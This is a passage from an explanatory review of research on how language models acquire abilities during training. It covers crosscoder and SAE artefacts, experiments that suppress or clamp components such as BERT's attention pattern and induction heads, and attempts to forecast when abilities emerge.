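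The labels are partly a matter of judgement. The researchers read the passages that activated each feature most strongly and described what the passages had in common. They did not see the feature's shares when they did this, which reduces the risk that they labelled early features as simple because they expected them to be. But the distinction between word pieces and grammar is not always clear. In one table they describe a feature as a detector for the word piece "-ists", which is a spelling pattern, and in another they describe the same feature as a detector for plural nouns that end in "-ists", which is partly grammatical.

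### Features that depend on the tool

Crosscoders can also split one lasting feature into several short-lived ones. Ge and colleagues found three features that responded to long repeated passages. Each was present during a different stretch of training and was then suddenly replaced by another. From step 2,000 onwards, almost exactly one such feature was active at each checkpoint, but the total number grew with the size of the crosscoder. The researchers think the responses had changed slightly over training. Such splitting was rare and mostly affected features active on many tokens. Still, whether a feature counts as modified or replaced can depend on how many features the crosscoder has room for.

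The sparsity penalty described above can also make shared features look as if they exist in only one model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base version of the language model Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. A crosscoder with this penalty found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat version, but many were present in both. In some cases, the penalty had shrunk a weak but real direction in the base model to zero. In others, the crosscoder had rebuilt the same information in the base model from different features. These errors mostly disappeared when the researchers replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest features in each batch.

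Bayazit and colleagues used the version with the penalty. They measured each feature's effect instead of the length of its direction, but this does not fully avoid the problem. A feature can influence a checkpoint's output only through its direction at that checkpoint, so if the penalty shrinks that direction to zero, the indirect effect is also zero. Minder and colleagues did not test pretraining checkpoints, so nobody knows how many of the apparent gains and losses the penalty caused.

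Other methods can show whether the findings depend on crosscoders. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024), which used a linked series of SAEs, reports that features for single tokens are usually present from the first checkpoints, while features for concepts form gradually. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained a separate SAE at each of seven Pythia checkpoints and matched features that were active on the same tokens. In the 160-million-parameter model, 37 of the 51 long-lasting features they identified were already present at step 1,000. These features responded to much the same inputs from early in training, but their directions kept changing.

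The researchers then switched off all 51 features together, which raised the loss by 0.90. Switching off 49 similarly broad but shorter-lived features raised it by 0.57, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. The difference was clearer in the 410-million-parameter model, at 0.52 against 0.14. This suggests that features shared across many checkpoints matter more than similar features with shorter histories.

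Stecher and colleagues also report that the number of new features appearing per training step fell about 40-fold early in training. Part of this fall may come from the spacing of their checkpoints. The first interval covers 1,000 steps and the second covers 9,000. If unreliable matching produced the same number of false "new" features in each interval, the rate per step would fall ninefold even if the model were changing at a constant pace.

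The random seed used to train the tool matters most for the early word-piece detectors. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others. Features that almost never reappeared were often triggered by spelling or punctuation. Automatic descriptions mentioned a "substring" for 39% of them, compared with 11% of the stable features. Unstable features also had little effect on the model's predictions. Bayazit and colleagues selected features with large effects, so they may have left out many unstable ones.

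Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features differed in their individual directions from one SAE to another, but together occupied much the same region of the activations in every SAE. A finding about a whole group of word-piece features may therefore be more reliable than a finding about how any one of them changed during training. Bayazit and colleagues trained each crosscoder with three seeds, but they used the repeats to measure reconstruction quality, not to test whether the same features gained and lost importance each time.

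## Experiments that change the training run

Most of the studies described so far examine checkpoints from ordinary training runs. Ablating a component at a checkpoint shows whether the model needs it at that point in training. To find out whether the model needed the component to acquire an ability, researchers have to repeat the training with something changed.

### Necessity for output and necessity for learning

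A component is necessary for output if removing it from a trained model makes the model's answers worse, and necessary for learning if the model would not have acquired the ability without it. Barez and colleagues make this distinction for induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Worse answers after removing an induction head from a trained model do not show that the head's formation caused the ability to develop.

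A finished model might rely on one head to choose between "is" and "are", even though another head would have learned the same job if the first had never formed. A component can also help the model learn early in training and become redundant later. Ablation can also make a useless component look important. If one head adds a misleading signal and a later head cancels it, removing only the first head makes the answers worse because the later head still applies its correction.

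Two experiments from the section on circuits tested whether a mechanism is necessary for learning. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily, and Zucchet and colleagues gave new models the attention patterns of a partly trained one. Other researchers have penalised a component, supplied part of it from the start, or changed the training data.

### A sudden change in BERT's attention

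In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues studied attention between grammatically linked words. In "The keys open the cabinet", "keys" is the subject of "open" and "cabinet" is its object. Some attention heads in a trained BERT specialise in one kind of link, such as that between a verb and its object.

To measure this pattern, the researchers treated each head as a guesser. For a given word, the head's guess is the other word with the strongest attention between the two, in either direction. They picked the best head for each kind of link and computed

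attachment score = words for which the chosen head finds the right partner / all words

They trained BERT with three seeds and dated each breakthrough to the step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where f is the measure and Δ a fixed number of steps. If a score goes from 20 to 22 to 50, the value at the middle checkpoint is 28 − 2 = 26. The jumps were also plain on the graphs.

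In all three runs, the loss fell steeply between 20,000 and 30,000 steps, or about 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens. (The paper equates 100,000 steps with 13 million tokens, but its batch settings give 13 billion.) The attachment score jumped at the start of this drop and soon levelled off. BLiMP scores rose most sharply a little later, while the loss was still falling. Both jumps remained when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing scores with measures of how much attention went to the right word and what share of the probability went to the acceptable sentence.

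This order suggests that the attention pattern made the grammatical gains possible, but comparing finished models does not reveal this. Across the 25 MultiBERTs, the final attachment score did not correlate with loss or with BLiMP scores. A researcher with only those models could easily have dismissed the pattern as irrelevant, which seems to be the example behind Chen's talk on misleading endpoints. The correlation may be missing because a model needs a certain amount of the pattern and gains little from more. When the researchers encouraged the pattern, grammar scores began to rise sharply before the attachment score had finished rising, which fits this explanation.

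### Penalising the pattern

To test whether BERT needed the pattern, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ γ(i, j), summed over all pairs of linked words i and j

γ(i, j) = strongest attention from i to j + strongest attention from j to i

"Strongest" means the highest value in any head of any layer. An automatic parser supplied the links. When λ is positive, attention between linked words raises the total loss, so training weakens the pattern, and when λ is negative, training strengthens it.

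The researchers set λ to 0.001 for suppression. If the strongest attention from "keys" to "open" is 0.6 and the strongest in the other direction is 0.3, the pair adds 0.001 × (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.0009 to the loss. A passage with 400 such pairs adds 0.36, which is substantial when the ordinary loss is about 2.

The table gives averages over three seeds. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks on which the researchers fine-tuned each model before testing it.

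| Treatment of the pattern | Loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP | GLUE | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% | 0.74 | 1.55 | 75% | 0.74 |
| Promotion throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 0.59 | 2.17 | 77% | 0.63 |
| Suppression throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 0.69 | 1.76 | 62% | 0.73 |
| Suppression for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 0.74 | 1.55 | 76% | 0.75 |

When the pattern was suppressed throughout training, there was no clear jump in either the attachment score or the BLiMP score. This is good evidence that the pattern, or something closely tied to it, was necessary for the usual gain in grammar. The suppressed models still passed more than half of the BLiMP pairs, perhaps by using word frequencies and familiar phrases. The size of the final gap is uncertain because both averages have standard errors of five percentage points. On GLUE, the suppressed models had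 almost caught up by 300,000 steps, so they had learned other ways to do much of what those tasks require.

Strengthening a pattern that helps with grammar made the model worse at most other things. Promoting the pattern throughout training lowered the loss faster at first but left it much higher later. It also reduced GLUE scores, but not BLiMP scores.

### Suppressing the pattern for a short time

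With the attention pattern suppressed, the loss began to fall steeply after about 6,000 steps, well before the usual drop. Chen and colleagues think the model was learning an alternative strategy that normally competes with the pattern. This strategy seems to have relied on wider context, since predictions of hidden words improved first when the model could see long stretches of text. Attention also depended less on how close words were to each other.

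This suggested that a brief delay might let a model learn some of both strategies. The researchers tried removing the penalty after different numbers of steps. When they removed it after 3,000, the attention pattern appeared sooner and more strongly than in an ordinary run. The loss at 100,000 steps was 0.02 lower, but BLiMP and GLUE scores were not significantly better, and by 300,000 steps the advantage in loss had disappeared. They chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest loss at 100,000, which may slightly exaggerate the benefit.

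Longer suppression weakened the later jump in attention and eventually prevented it. The worst models came from runs where the penalty ended at around 6,000 steps, just as the alternative strategy was forming. Any abrupt change to the loss may be especially harmful when a strategy is forming.

These runs also strengthen the case that the pattern leads to the grammatical gains. When the researchers moved the jump in attention earlier or later, the rise in BLiMP scores consistently followed it. In an ordinary run, the same order could have been a coincidence.

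The penalty may still have affected more than grammar. Grammatically linked words are often close together, so penalising attention between them also discourages attention to nearby words. The suppressed models may have failed BLiMP pairs partly because they made less use of local context. Chen and colleagues accept that their intervention may have acted on something associated with the pattern rather than on the pattern itself. Penalising attention between equally close words with no grammatical link would help to separate the effect of suppressing grammatical attention from the effect of using less local context.

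### Holding parts of an induction head fixed

The opposite approach, called clamping, is to supply a working component from the first training step and let the model learn the rest. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh et al., 2024) applied clamping to a two-layer transformer that learned to label handwritten characters. Each input shows two characters with their labels and then repeats one of the characters, as in "A 0 B 1 A", where the answer is 0. The labels change from one input to the next, so the model can't memorise them. At first the model splits its probability between the two labels in the input, and then its loss drops suddenly as induction heads form.

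Ablating any one of the eight heads in the finished model's second layer lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point. The researchers then trained the model from scratch eight times, keeping a different one of these heads active each time and switching off the other seven. The model learned the task almost perfectly with any one head, but more slowly than with all eight. No particular head was therefore necessary for learning the task or for performing it after training. How quickly the model learned with a given head alone also did not predict that head's strength in the full model. The second-strongest head in the full model was the third slowest when it trained alone.

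To explain the sudden drop in loss, the researchers considered parts that are useful only in combination. In a simplified version, three numbers a, b and c all have to grow until their product is 1. With squared error, training increases a at a rate proportional to

b × c × (1 − a × b × c)

If all three start at 0.1, this is about 0.01, so a barely changes. If b and c are already 1, it is 0.9, so a improves about 90 times as fast at first, then slows smoothly as it approaches its target. A long plateau followed by a sudden drop can therefore come from parts that would each improve smoothly if the others were in place.

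An induction circuit has to carry information forward from the previous token, match the repeated character to its earlier occurrence, and copy the label to the output. The researchers looked for parts of the transformer that do these things, using only its strongest second-layer head.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Fall in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | everything | sudden, over about 200,000 iterations |
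| Attention to the previous token | everything else | sudden, much as before |
| The whole first-layer step | matching and copying | sudden, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | the first-layer step and matching | short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| The first-layer step and copying | matching | close to smooth |
| The first-layer step and matching | copying | smooth |

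Earlier accounts focused on how an induction head finds the right token, and often assumed that copying it was easy. These runs show that learning to copy also contributes to the delay.

Measurements of an ordinary run would not have shown that copying improves smoothly when perfect matching is present throughout training. When the researchers took checkpoints from an ordinary run and gave each one perfect matching, the loss still dropped suddenly across the checkpoints. Copying had developed slowly in that run because matching was poor for most of it, and correcting the matching afterwards could not undo that. Any progress measure taken from checkpoints has the same limitation, even one that uses ablations.

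Adding more kinds of character or more labels made the drop in the usual loss curve come later. Clamping also showed that these delays had different causes. More kinds of character made matching slower to learn but not copying, while more labels made copying slower to learn but not matching.

Supplying a component can have side effects too. When the researchers forced every first-layer head to attend to the previous token, learning slowed severely, probably because some of those heads normally help with copying. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) tested whether the rest of the model helps an induction head emerge. It summarised a small transformer with 19 numbers, three of which together form an induction head. When the researchers removed the other 16 during training, the induction head still emerged, slightly sooner.

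### Competing strategies that share components

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same research group, used a similar task, but each character kept one label throughout training. The model could therefore answer either by reading the label shown beside the matching character, which is in-context learning, or by remembering the label from training.

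A model can answer ordinary inputs correctly either by reading the label from the context or by recalling it from training. To distinguish these strategies, the researchers swapped the labels in the context. If A always had the label 0 and B the label 1 during training, the test input is "A 1 B 0 A". The model answers 1 if it uses the context and 0 if it uses memory. Early in training the model used the context, but later it switched to memory. Even then, it used a remembered label only if that label appeared somewhere in the input.

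The second-layer heads hardly changed during this switch. They took on a new role because the first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous token and attended to the current token instead. Singh and colleagues therefore asked whether the memory strategy had helped in-context learning emerge.

Researchers trained a new model on inputs with reshuffled labels, where memory is useless, and its learning plateaued for a long time. When they fixed its second layer and output weights at their values from the end of the original run, it quickly learned to use the context. Those weights might have kept traces of the original model's earlier in-context learning, so the researchers repeated the test with weights from a run in which only memory worked. Weights saved between about 10 and 32 million training inputs into that run still helped, but earlier and later ones did not. Once the memory strategy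 had fully formed, in-context learning did not emerge even when the researchers returned to data that allowed both strategies.

The two strategies therefore competed for the first layer while sharing the second. This complicates experiments like the one with BERT, because suppressing one strategy can remove parts that another strategy needs. The result also suggested a way to keep in-context learning by using the same drawing of a character in the example and the question, instead of two different drawings of it. In-context learning then persisted, including in a 12-layer model.

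### Removing the incentive to copy

Changes to training data can decide which of two rival rules a model learns, as an earlier section describes. A related method keeps the same text but changes which tokens count towards the loss. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to test whether the sudden formation of induction heads is necessary for other kinds of in-context learning.

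In one experiment, researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model with Pythia's settings on 41.7 billion tokens. A token did not count towards the loss if it completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the same passage. After one "Mrs Dursley", for example, the model would still read a second one, but training would not reward it for predicting "Dursley". This rule excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss.

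At the end of training, the model with less incentive to copy had 66% lower accuracy, in relative terms, than an ordinary model at continuing repeated random sequences. Only one of its 128 attention heads ever became a strong match for the induction pattern, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and that head developed gradually. To check whether the number of excluded tokens was the cause, the researchers excluded the same number at random in another run. After 5,000 steps, the model from that run continued random sequences correctly 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the model with less incentive to copy.

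The researchers then tested 34 tasks that require more than copying. One prompt is "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", where the right answer is "Cairo". The altered model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. The altered model did better, at 22.1% against 15.1%, when none of the examples in the prompt had the same answer as the question. Some of the ordinary model's correct answers had therefore come from copying. On this version of the test, both models began to improve at about the same time.

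Şahin and colleagues contrast this with BERT, whose grammar scores did not jump without the attention pattern, whereas these tasks did not need induction heads to form suddenly. Olsson and colleagues had measured in-context learning by the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. That gap jumped in the ordinary model, but not when Şahin and colleagues left out tokens that copying could predict.

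The altered model could still copy to some extent, so the experiment does not show that in-context learning can develop without any induction heads. Both models also scored poorly on many of the tasks, averaging 4% to 6% on translation. The main comparison used one seed, although two further seeds and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models gave similar results.

### Formal derivations before text

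In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a 254-million-parameter model on logical derivations before training it on any ordinary text. They generated the derivations from 247 rules and used about 2.6 billion tokens of them. Each example gives the premises, the steps so far and the goal, and the model has to produce the next step. From the premises "P → Q", "Q → R" and "P", with the goal "R", it might first derive "Q" and then "R". They also varied the symbols at random, which made the model less likely to memorise particular letters.

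The researchers then replaced the parts of the model tied to the logical vocabulary, kept the other weights, and trained the model on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. For comparison, they first trained some models on algorithms such as sorting or on strings of matching brackets, and started others from random weights.

| Training before text | Accuracy on 17 simple tasks | Perplexity | Relative loss of accuracy after pruning |
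|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 11.18 | 24.7% |
| Algorithms | 76.8% | 11.09 | 31.6% |
| Brackets | 80.3% | 11.07 | 22.0% |
| Derivations | 87.4% | 11.07 | 14.4% |

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. Pruning here means setting the least important 40% of the weights to zero.

All four models reached about 80% on BLiMP within 10 to 25 billion tokens of text, and their scores then stayed close together. Their scores differed much more on the 17 tasks from *What do Language Models Learn and When?*. The model trained first on derivations reached an average of 80% on these tasks after 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the model with no earlier training. The latter finished at 77.3%, so it must have passed 80% only temporarily, and requiring models to stay above 80% would have given a different lead. The tasks emerged in a fairly similar order in these two models,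 with a rank correlation of 0.80.

The tasks are a weak basis for claims about reasoning. The researchers kept only those on which at least one model reached 80%. One task has a single test item, so if all tasks count equally, that item alone can move the average by 5.9 points. Four of the six "compositional" tasks amount to giving the first letter of the input with the right capitalization, and the other two have six items each.

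Cheng and colleagues also compared the models' internals. They measured how many directions a layer's activations effectively use:

effective number of directions = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the variation that lies along direction i. Four equal shares give 4, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2. This number rose and then fell as the models learned from text, and in the later stages it was lowest in the model that began with derivations. Its layers also formed clearer groups with similar activations.

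These differences lasted through training on 100 billion tokens of text. With about a third of its weights removed, the model given the early training still matched the unpruned model that had started from random weights. The researchers suggest that its more compact organisation explains this. But they did not change the organisation separately from the training data, so it could be a by-product of whatever made the model learn faster.

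The advantage over brackets and algorithms may not come from logic either. The derivations ran up to 2,048 tokens, while the other exercises stopped at 128, and the learning rate for derivations was twice as high. Practice with long sequences could explain part of the result. Each condition also had only one full run. The researchers trained three seeds for 10 billion tokens of text, but used them to check how similar the layers were, not when skills emerged.

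These samples are small mainly because every altered condition needs its own training run. In the clamping study, an ordinary run took about seven minutes on a laptop and the clamped runs took less, so the researchers could try many variations. No model in the experiments described here had more than 2.8 billion parameters. Nobody has shown that the same components are necessary for learning in much larger models, which may have more ways to learn the same ability.

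## Predicting later behaviour from internal measurements

Changing a training run can show what an ability depends on, but few developers can afford to repeat the training of a large model. A measurement that predicted an ability during the run, before it emerged, would be more useful to them. Prediction is also a strict test of internal measurements, because if they contain information that scores and loss lack, they should give better forecasts for a new run.

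Most of the evidence so far does not show that internal measurements can predict behaviour in advance. Progress measures in grokking and Concept Energy in Pythia both changed before behaviour did, but researchers computed them after the training runs had finished. Barez and colleagues write that nearly all demonstrations of internal changes preceding behaviour are retrospective.

### What counts as a forecast

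An alarm that went off at step 1 of every training run would come before every ability, but it would be useless. It would also go off in runs where the ability never appears, and it would give no idea of the date. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, therefore argues that researchers should fix the alarm rule before they see the runs that test it. They should report its lead,

lead = step when the ability appears − step when the alarm goes off

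together with its false-alarm rate, the share of runs without the ability in which the alarm still goes off. Measuring that rate requires runs in which the ability cannot form. A run that merely stopped early is a poor substitute, because the alarm might have proved right. A forecast should also give a range of dates, and researchers should check how often the true date falls inside it.

An internal signal also has to beat cheaper predictions. For induction heads, the training settings alone predict a lot. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters and found that

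tokens read at emergence ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where B is the number of passages in each training step and C is their length in tokens. Pythia uses 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, so the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens. The predicted and observed dates had a correlation of 0.986, though this describes how well the formula fits the data, which is easier than predicting new runs. Model size had no significant effect.

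The formula gives the same point in training for every seed, because B and C don't depend on the seed. An internal signal can therefore improve on the formula by predicting which of several runs with the same settings will form induction heads first.

### Effective rank and its three phases

Some internal measurements require no knowledge of how a model solves a task. One is effective rank, which Cheng and colleagues also calculated. It is the effective number of directions in which the activations vary, and equals exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i. Suppose a model has only two activations, and four texts produce the values (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The variance is 9 along the diagonal on which both numbers rise together and 1 at right angles to it, so the shares are 0.9 and 0.1 and the effective rank is about 1.4. It would be 2 if the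 points spread equally in both directions, and 1 if they all lay on a line.

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured effective rank at checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Pythia models. They ran 15,000 passages of web text through each checkpoint and computed effective rank from the last layer's activations at the final token. The loss fell almost steadily, but effective rank collapsed while the learning rate was still increasing, grew two- to threefold, and then fell again as the variation in activations became concentrated in fewer directions.

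The researchers related these phases to behaviour by comparing Pythia's predictions with those of a model that looks up the longest matching phrase in the training text. The predictions became more alike during expansion and were most alike near its end. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose during both expansion and compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA, which requires the model to produce a fact, rose mostly during compression.

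Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a simple linear model trained by gradient descent. This required that some tokens be more common than others and that the model have fewer activations than there were tokens in the vocabulary. The model separated common tokens first and rare ones later, when it had to reuse directions. If either condition was missing, effective rank rose and levelled off without later compression.

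This plausibly explains the phases, but not the abilities that appear during them. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational. The phases also can't identify which ability is coming, because they occurred in Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, which differ greatly in what they can do. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training, so someone watching a run could not be sure which phase was the last.

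Directions with less variation can still matter when the effective rank is low. Keeping only the ten directions with the most variation reduced the 1-billion-parameter Pythia's accuracy on SciQ from 84% to 23%, whereas removing the top directions had little effect.

### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes the loss around a checkpoint's weights. If the weights can change in many ways without raising the loss, the LLC is low and the model counts as simpler. Near a point of lowest loss, and leaving out a slowly changing factor,

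volume of nearby weights with extra loss below ε ≈ constant × ε^LLC

In a model with two weights, if moving either weight away from its best value raises the loss by the square of the distance, the acceptable weights form a disc. Dividing ε by four also divides the disc's area by four, so the LLC is 1. If only one weight affects the loss, the acceptable weights form a strip. Dividing ε by four then halves the strip's width, so the LLC is 1/2.

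Real models have too many weights for this calculation. Researchers instead take random steps around the checkpoint, favouring weights with low loss, and measure how far the loss rises on average. A larger rise means a higher LLC.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the LLC of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters throughout its training. They used brief plateaus in the LLC curve to divide training into stages, then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

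| Steps | Changes they found |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | predictions approach those of a bigram model |
| 900 to 6,500 | common longer phrases; word position begins to matter |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | previous-token heads begin to form; the LLC falls |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| after 17,000 | no significant change found |

The LLC can detect a change that nobody knew to look for, which a probe or a progress measure cannot do, but it does not identify the change. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) still lists the last stage as unexplained. Hoogland and colleagues also found that the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to exchange information in the second stage, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. They had to know which heads these would be in order to find this early sign.

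Later work has tested whether these estimates measure what they are meant to. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) estimated the LLC for individual attention heads in the same kind of model. Heads with the same function had similar LLC curves over training, and clustering the curves recovered the types of head. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) rounded the weights of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher LLC needed finer rounding, and the relation was nearly linear over a large range of checkpoints (R² = 0.98). This supports reading the LLC as a measure of complexity, although nobody knows its true value for a large transformer and the estimates depend on the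 estimator's settings.

None of these studies forecast anything. Theory also gives a reason to doubt that the LLC alone could predict when a change will happen. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, analysed small networks in which the general solution has a lower LLC than the memorised one. The LLC indicates which solution the theory favours, but when the network switches depends on how training moves the weights.

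### Hard tasks, easy tasks and a collapse that always comes first

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, tested whether effective rank changes before particular abilities appear. Billa trained six transformers, with 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once, and counted a task as acquired when a model's accuracy stayed at or above 50% for three checkpoints in a row. For each task, Billa computed effective rank from examples of that task, using singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances in the example above. The resulting numbers are not comparable with Li and colleagues'.

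In every model, effective rank fell sharply for every task within the first 200 to 1,000 steps, then recovered. The table shows when some of the models acquired five of the tasks at medium difficulty.

| Task | 405,000 parameters | 7.4 million | 151 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | step 700 | 400 | 400 |
| Sorting | 1,100 | 900 | 500 |
| Addition | 5,700 | 3,900 | 2,600 |
| Modular arithmetic | 6,500 | 5,000 | 3,500 |
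| Multiplication | 6,900 | 4,700 | 3,400 |

Billa classes addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication as hard tasks. In every model, effective rank reached its low point before the model learned them. The models usually learned the easy tasks during or shortly after the collapse in rank, so there was little or no lead time.

The perfect record for hard tasks is weaker evidence than it seems. The low point comes at about the same time for every task, and Billa classed tasks as hard because the models learned them late. Anything that happens in the first 1,000 steps will come before an ability that appears at step 2,600 or later. Among the hard tasks, effective rank did not predict which ability would come first. The smallest model never learned to multiply two-digit numbers. This case could have shown whether the collapse also occurs when no ability follows, but Billa left it out of the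 count.

Billa also concluded from probes that the activations contained the answers before the models could give them. Just before the smallest model acquired two-digit addition, a probe identified the correct next digit 75% of the time, while the model got the whole sum right only 43% of the time. Most of this gap could come from scoring the probe on single digits and the model on whole sums. A sum can have three digits, and if each were independently right 75% of the time, the whole sum would be right 42% of the time.

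Billa found that changes in effective rank did not come early enough to predict when Pythia models would gain ability on seven standard tests, including subject-verb agreement, simple arithmetic and factual recall. Effective rank for these tests reached its lowest point between steps 32 and 256. Billa attributes this to the tests being easy for Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters, so that ability and geometry change together.

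The choice of metric may also have contributed. Accuracy is not always well defined on these tests, so Billa used the probability of the right answer to determine when the abilities emerged. In the smaller models, that measure crossed its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50%.

Billa then screened seven more tests to find one that was hard for the largest model, and chose a logical deduction task. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia scored 0% through step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end of training. Effective rank had collapsed by step 32 and recovered by step 1,000. The reported lead of about 49,000 steps is the gap between that recovery and the 24% score at step 50,000.

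But the 410-million-parameter model showed the same collapse at step 32, and its accuracy on the task peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%. It never acquired the ability by Billa's 50% standard, so an alarm based on the collapse would have been false. Li and colleagues found a similar early collapse with ordinary web text, which suggests that the collapse has little to do with deduction.

### Forecasting when one run will learn to copy

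Howe's study tests whether a more specific signal, the formation of a previous-token head, gives warning of copying. It might, because an induction head usually depends on an earlier head that attends to the previous token. Howe measured copying by how far a model's loss falls, in nats, when a random sequence repeats.

In five public Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, the previous-token head appeared before the copying advantage. After 1.07 billion tokens, the head's score was 0.37, about ten times its starting level, while the copying advantage was 0.02. By the next checkpoint, at 2.1 billion tokens, the copying advantage had risen to 9.7. Howe compared the head's score, used as an early warning, with the best possible threshold on the loss, chosen with hindsight. The head's score gave the earlier warning in four of the five models.

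In two generations of OLMo, previous-token heads also appeared before the models passed Howe's copying threshold. One model had such a head after 8 billion tokens but did not pass the threshold until 12 billion. Aoyama and colleagues had left OLMo out because they expected the change to come before its first public checkpoint, at about 4 billion tokens.

We cannot tell from the five Pythia models whether the signal predicts differences between seeds, because Howe had only one run of each. All five began to copy at the same checkpoint, as the formula based on training settings predicts, so a constant forecast of 2.1 billion tokens does as well as any internal signal.

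The PolyPythias models include ten seeds per size, but they have no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, where the change occurs, so seeds that differed by 200 steps could look identical. The models may be more useful for studying abilities that vary more between seeds. Baherwani and colleagues found large differences between those seeds on several tasks, but they looked for the cause of each jump and did not try to forecast it.

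Howe therefore trained 45 small transformers on an artificial language in which some sequences repeat. Thirty had two layers and differed only in their random seeds. The other 15 could not learn to copy, because ten never saw repetition and five had only one layer. The alarm went off when a first-layer head's previous-token score reached 0.10, and copying counted as having emerged when the copying advantage reached 2 nats at two evaluations in a row.

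The 30 models learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarms occurred in nearly the same order as copying emerged, with a rank correlation of 0.977 and a median lead of 975 steps. The best loss threshold had the same correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps, so it detected copying as it emerged. Howe had planned to compare the two by correlation alone, so the prediction failed when they tied.

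Howe used half of the 30 runs to set the width of the forecast range and tested it on the other half. The forecast was that copying would emerge between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm, and it did in all 15 test runs. This 300-step range was about a sixth as wide as the gap between the earliest and latest models to start copying, so it added a lot to what could be predicted from the settings alone.

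Howe then preregistered the rule, publishing it before training new models to test it. The rule succeeded in all ten runs of a wider model with less repetition in its data, and in nine of ten runs on a different version of the language. It gave no false alarms in the six models that could not learn to copy. Howe registered it in a personal public repository, without a third party, but the record shows which rules came before the results.

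### When the alarm fails

The alarm had no false positives in the first experiment, partly because a previous-token head would not have helped the models trained without repetition to predict the next token. Howe had also wrongly predicted that they would form one anyway. A later experiment used a new language in which the previous token helped to predict the next one even without copying. All ten models that could not learn to copy set off the alarm falsely, as Howe had predicted.

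Neither the previous-token signal nor a rise in the copying advantage was reliable alone. Requiring both at the same evaluation removed these false alarms. The combined rule also correctly ranked ten models that learned to copy, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Across all the experiments, it had no false alarms in 33 models that could not copy, but with a sample of that size, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%.

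The fixed delay of about 975 steps failed as well. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the time between alarm and ability. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe noticed that the alarm tended to come at about 84% of the time to emergence, which suggested a proportional rule:

step of emergence ≈ 1.19 × step of alarm

Howe found this pattern after seeing the data, so it needed a separate test. In all five new runs with a different learning rate, copying emerged within the preregistered range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. But this range is much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, the forecast runs from about step 6,100 to step 7,500, which covers most of the steps at which copying emerged in the original 30 models. The proportional rule still holds when the training settings change, but it is much less useful for distinguishing seeds.

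An earlier part of the study shows the risk of relying on a signal found after the results are known. In 466 runs of networks that grok, one signal computed without labels appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning. In a preregistered check, it produced false alarms, and Howe found that it had mostly detected which runs had an altered training procedure. Another signal, the overall size of the weights, gave useful warnings in ordinary runs but none when the alterations broke its usual link with generalisation.

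### Watching abilities form in larger runs

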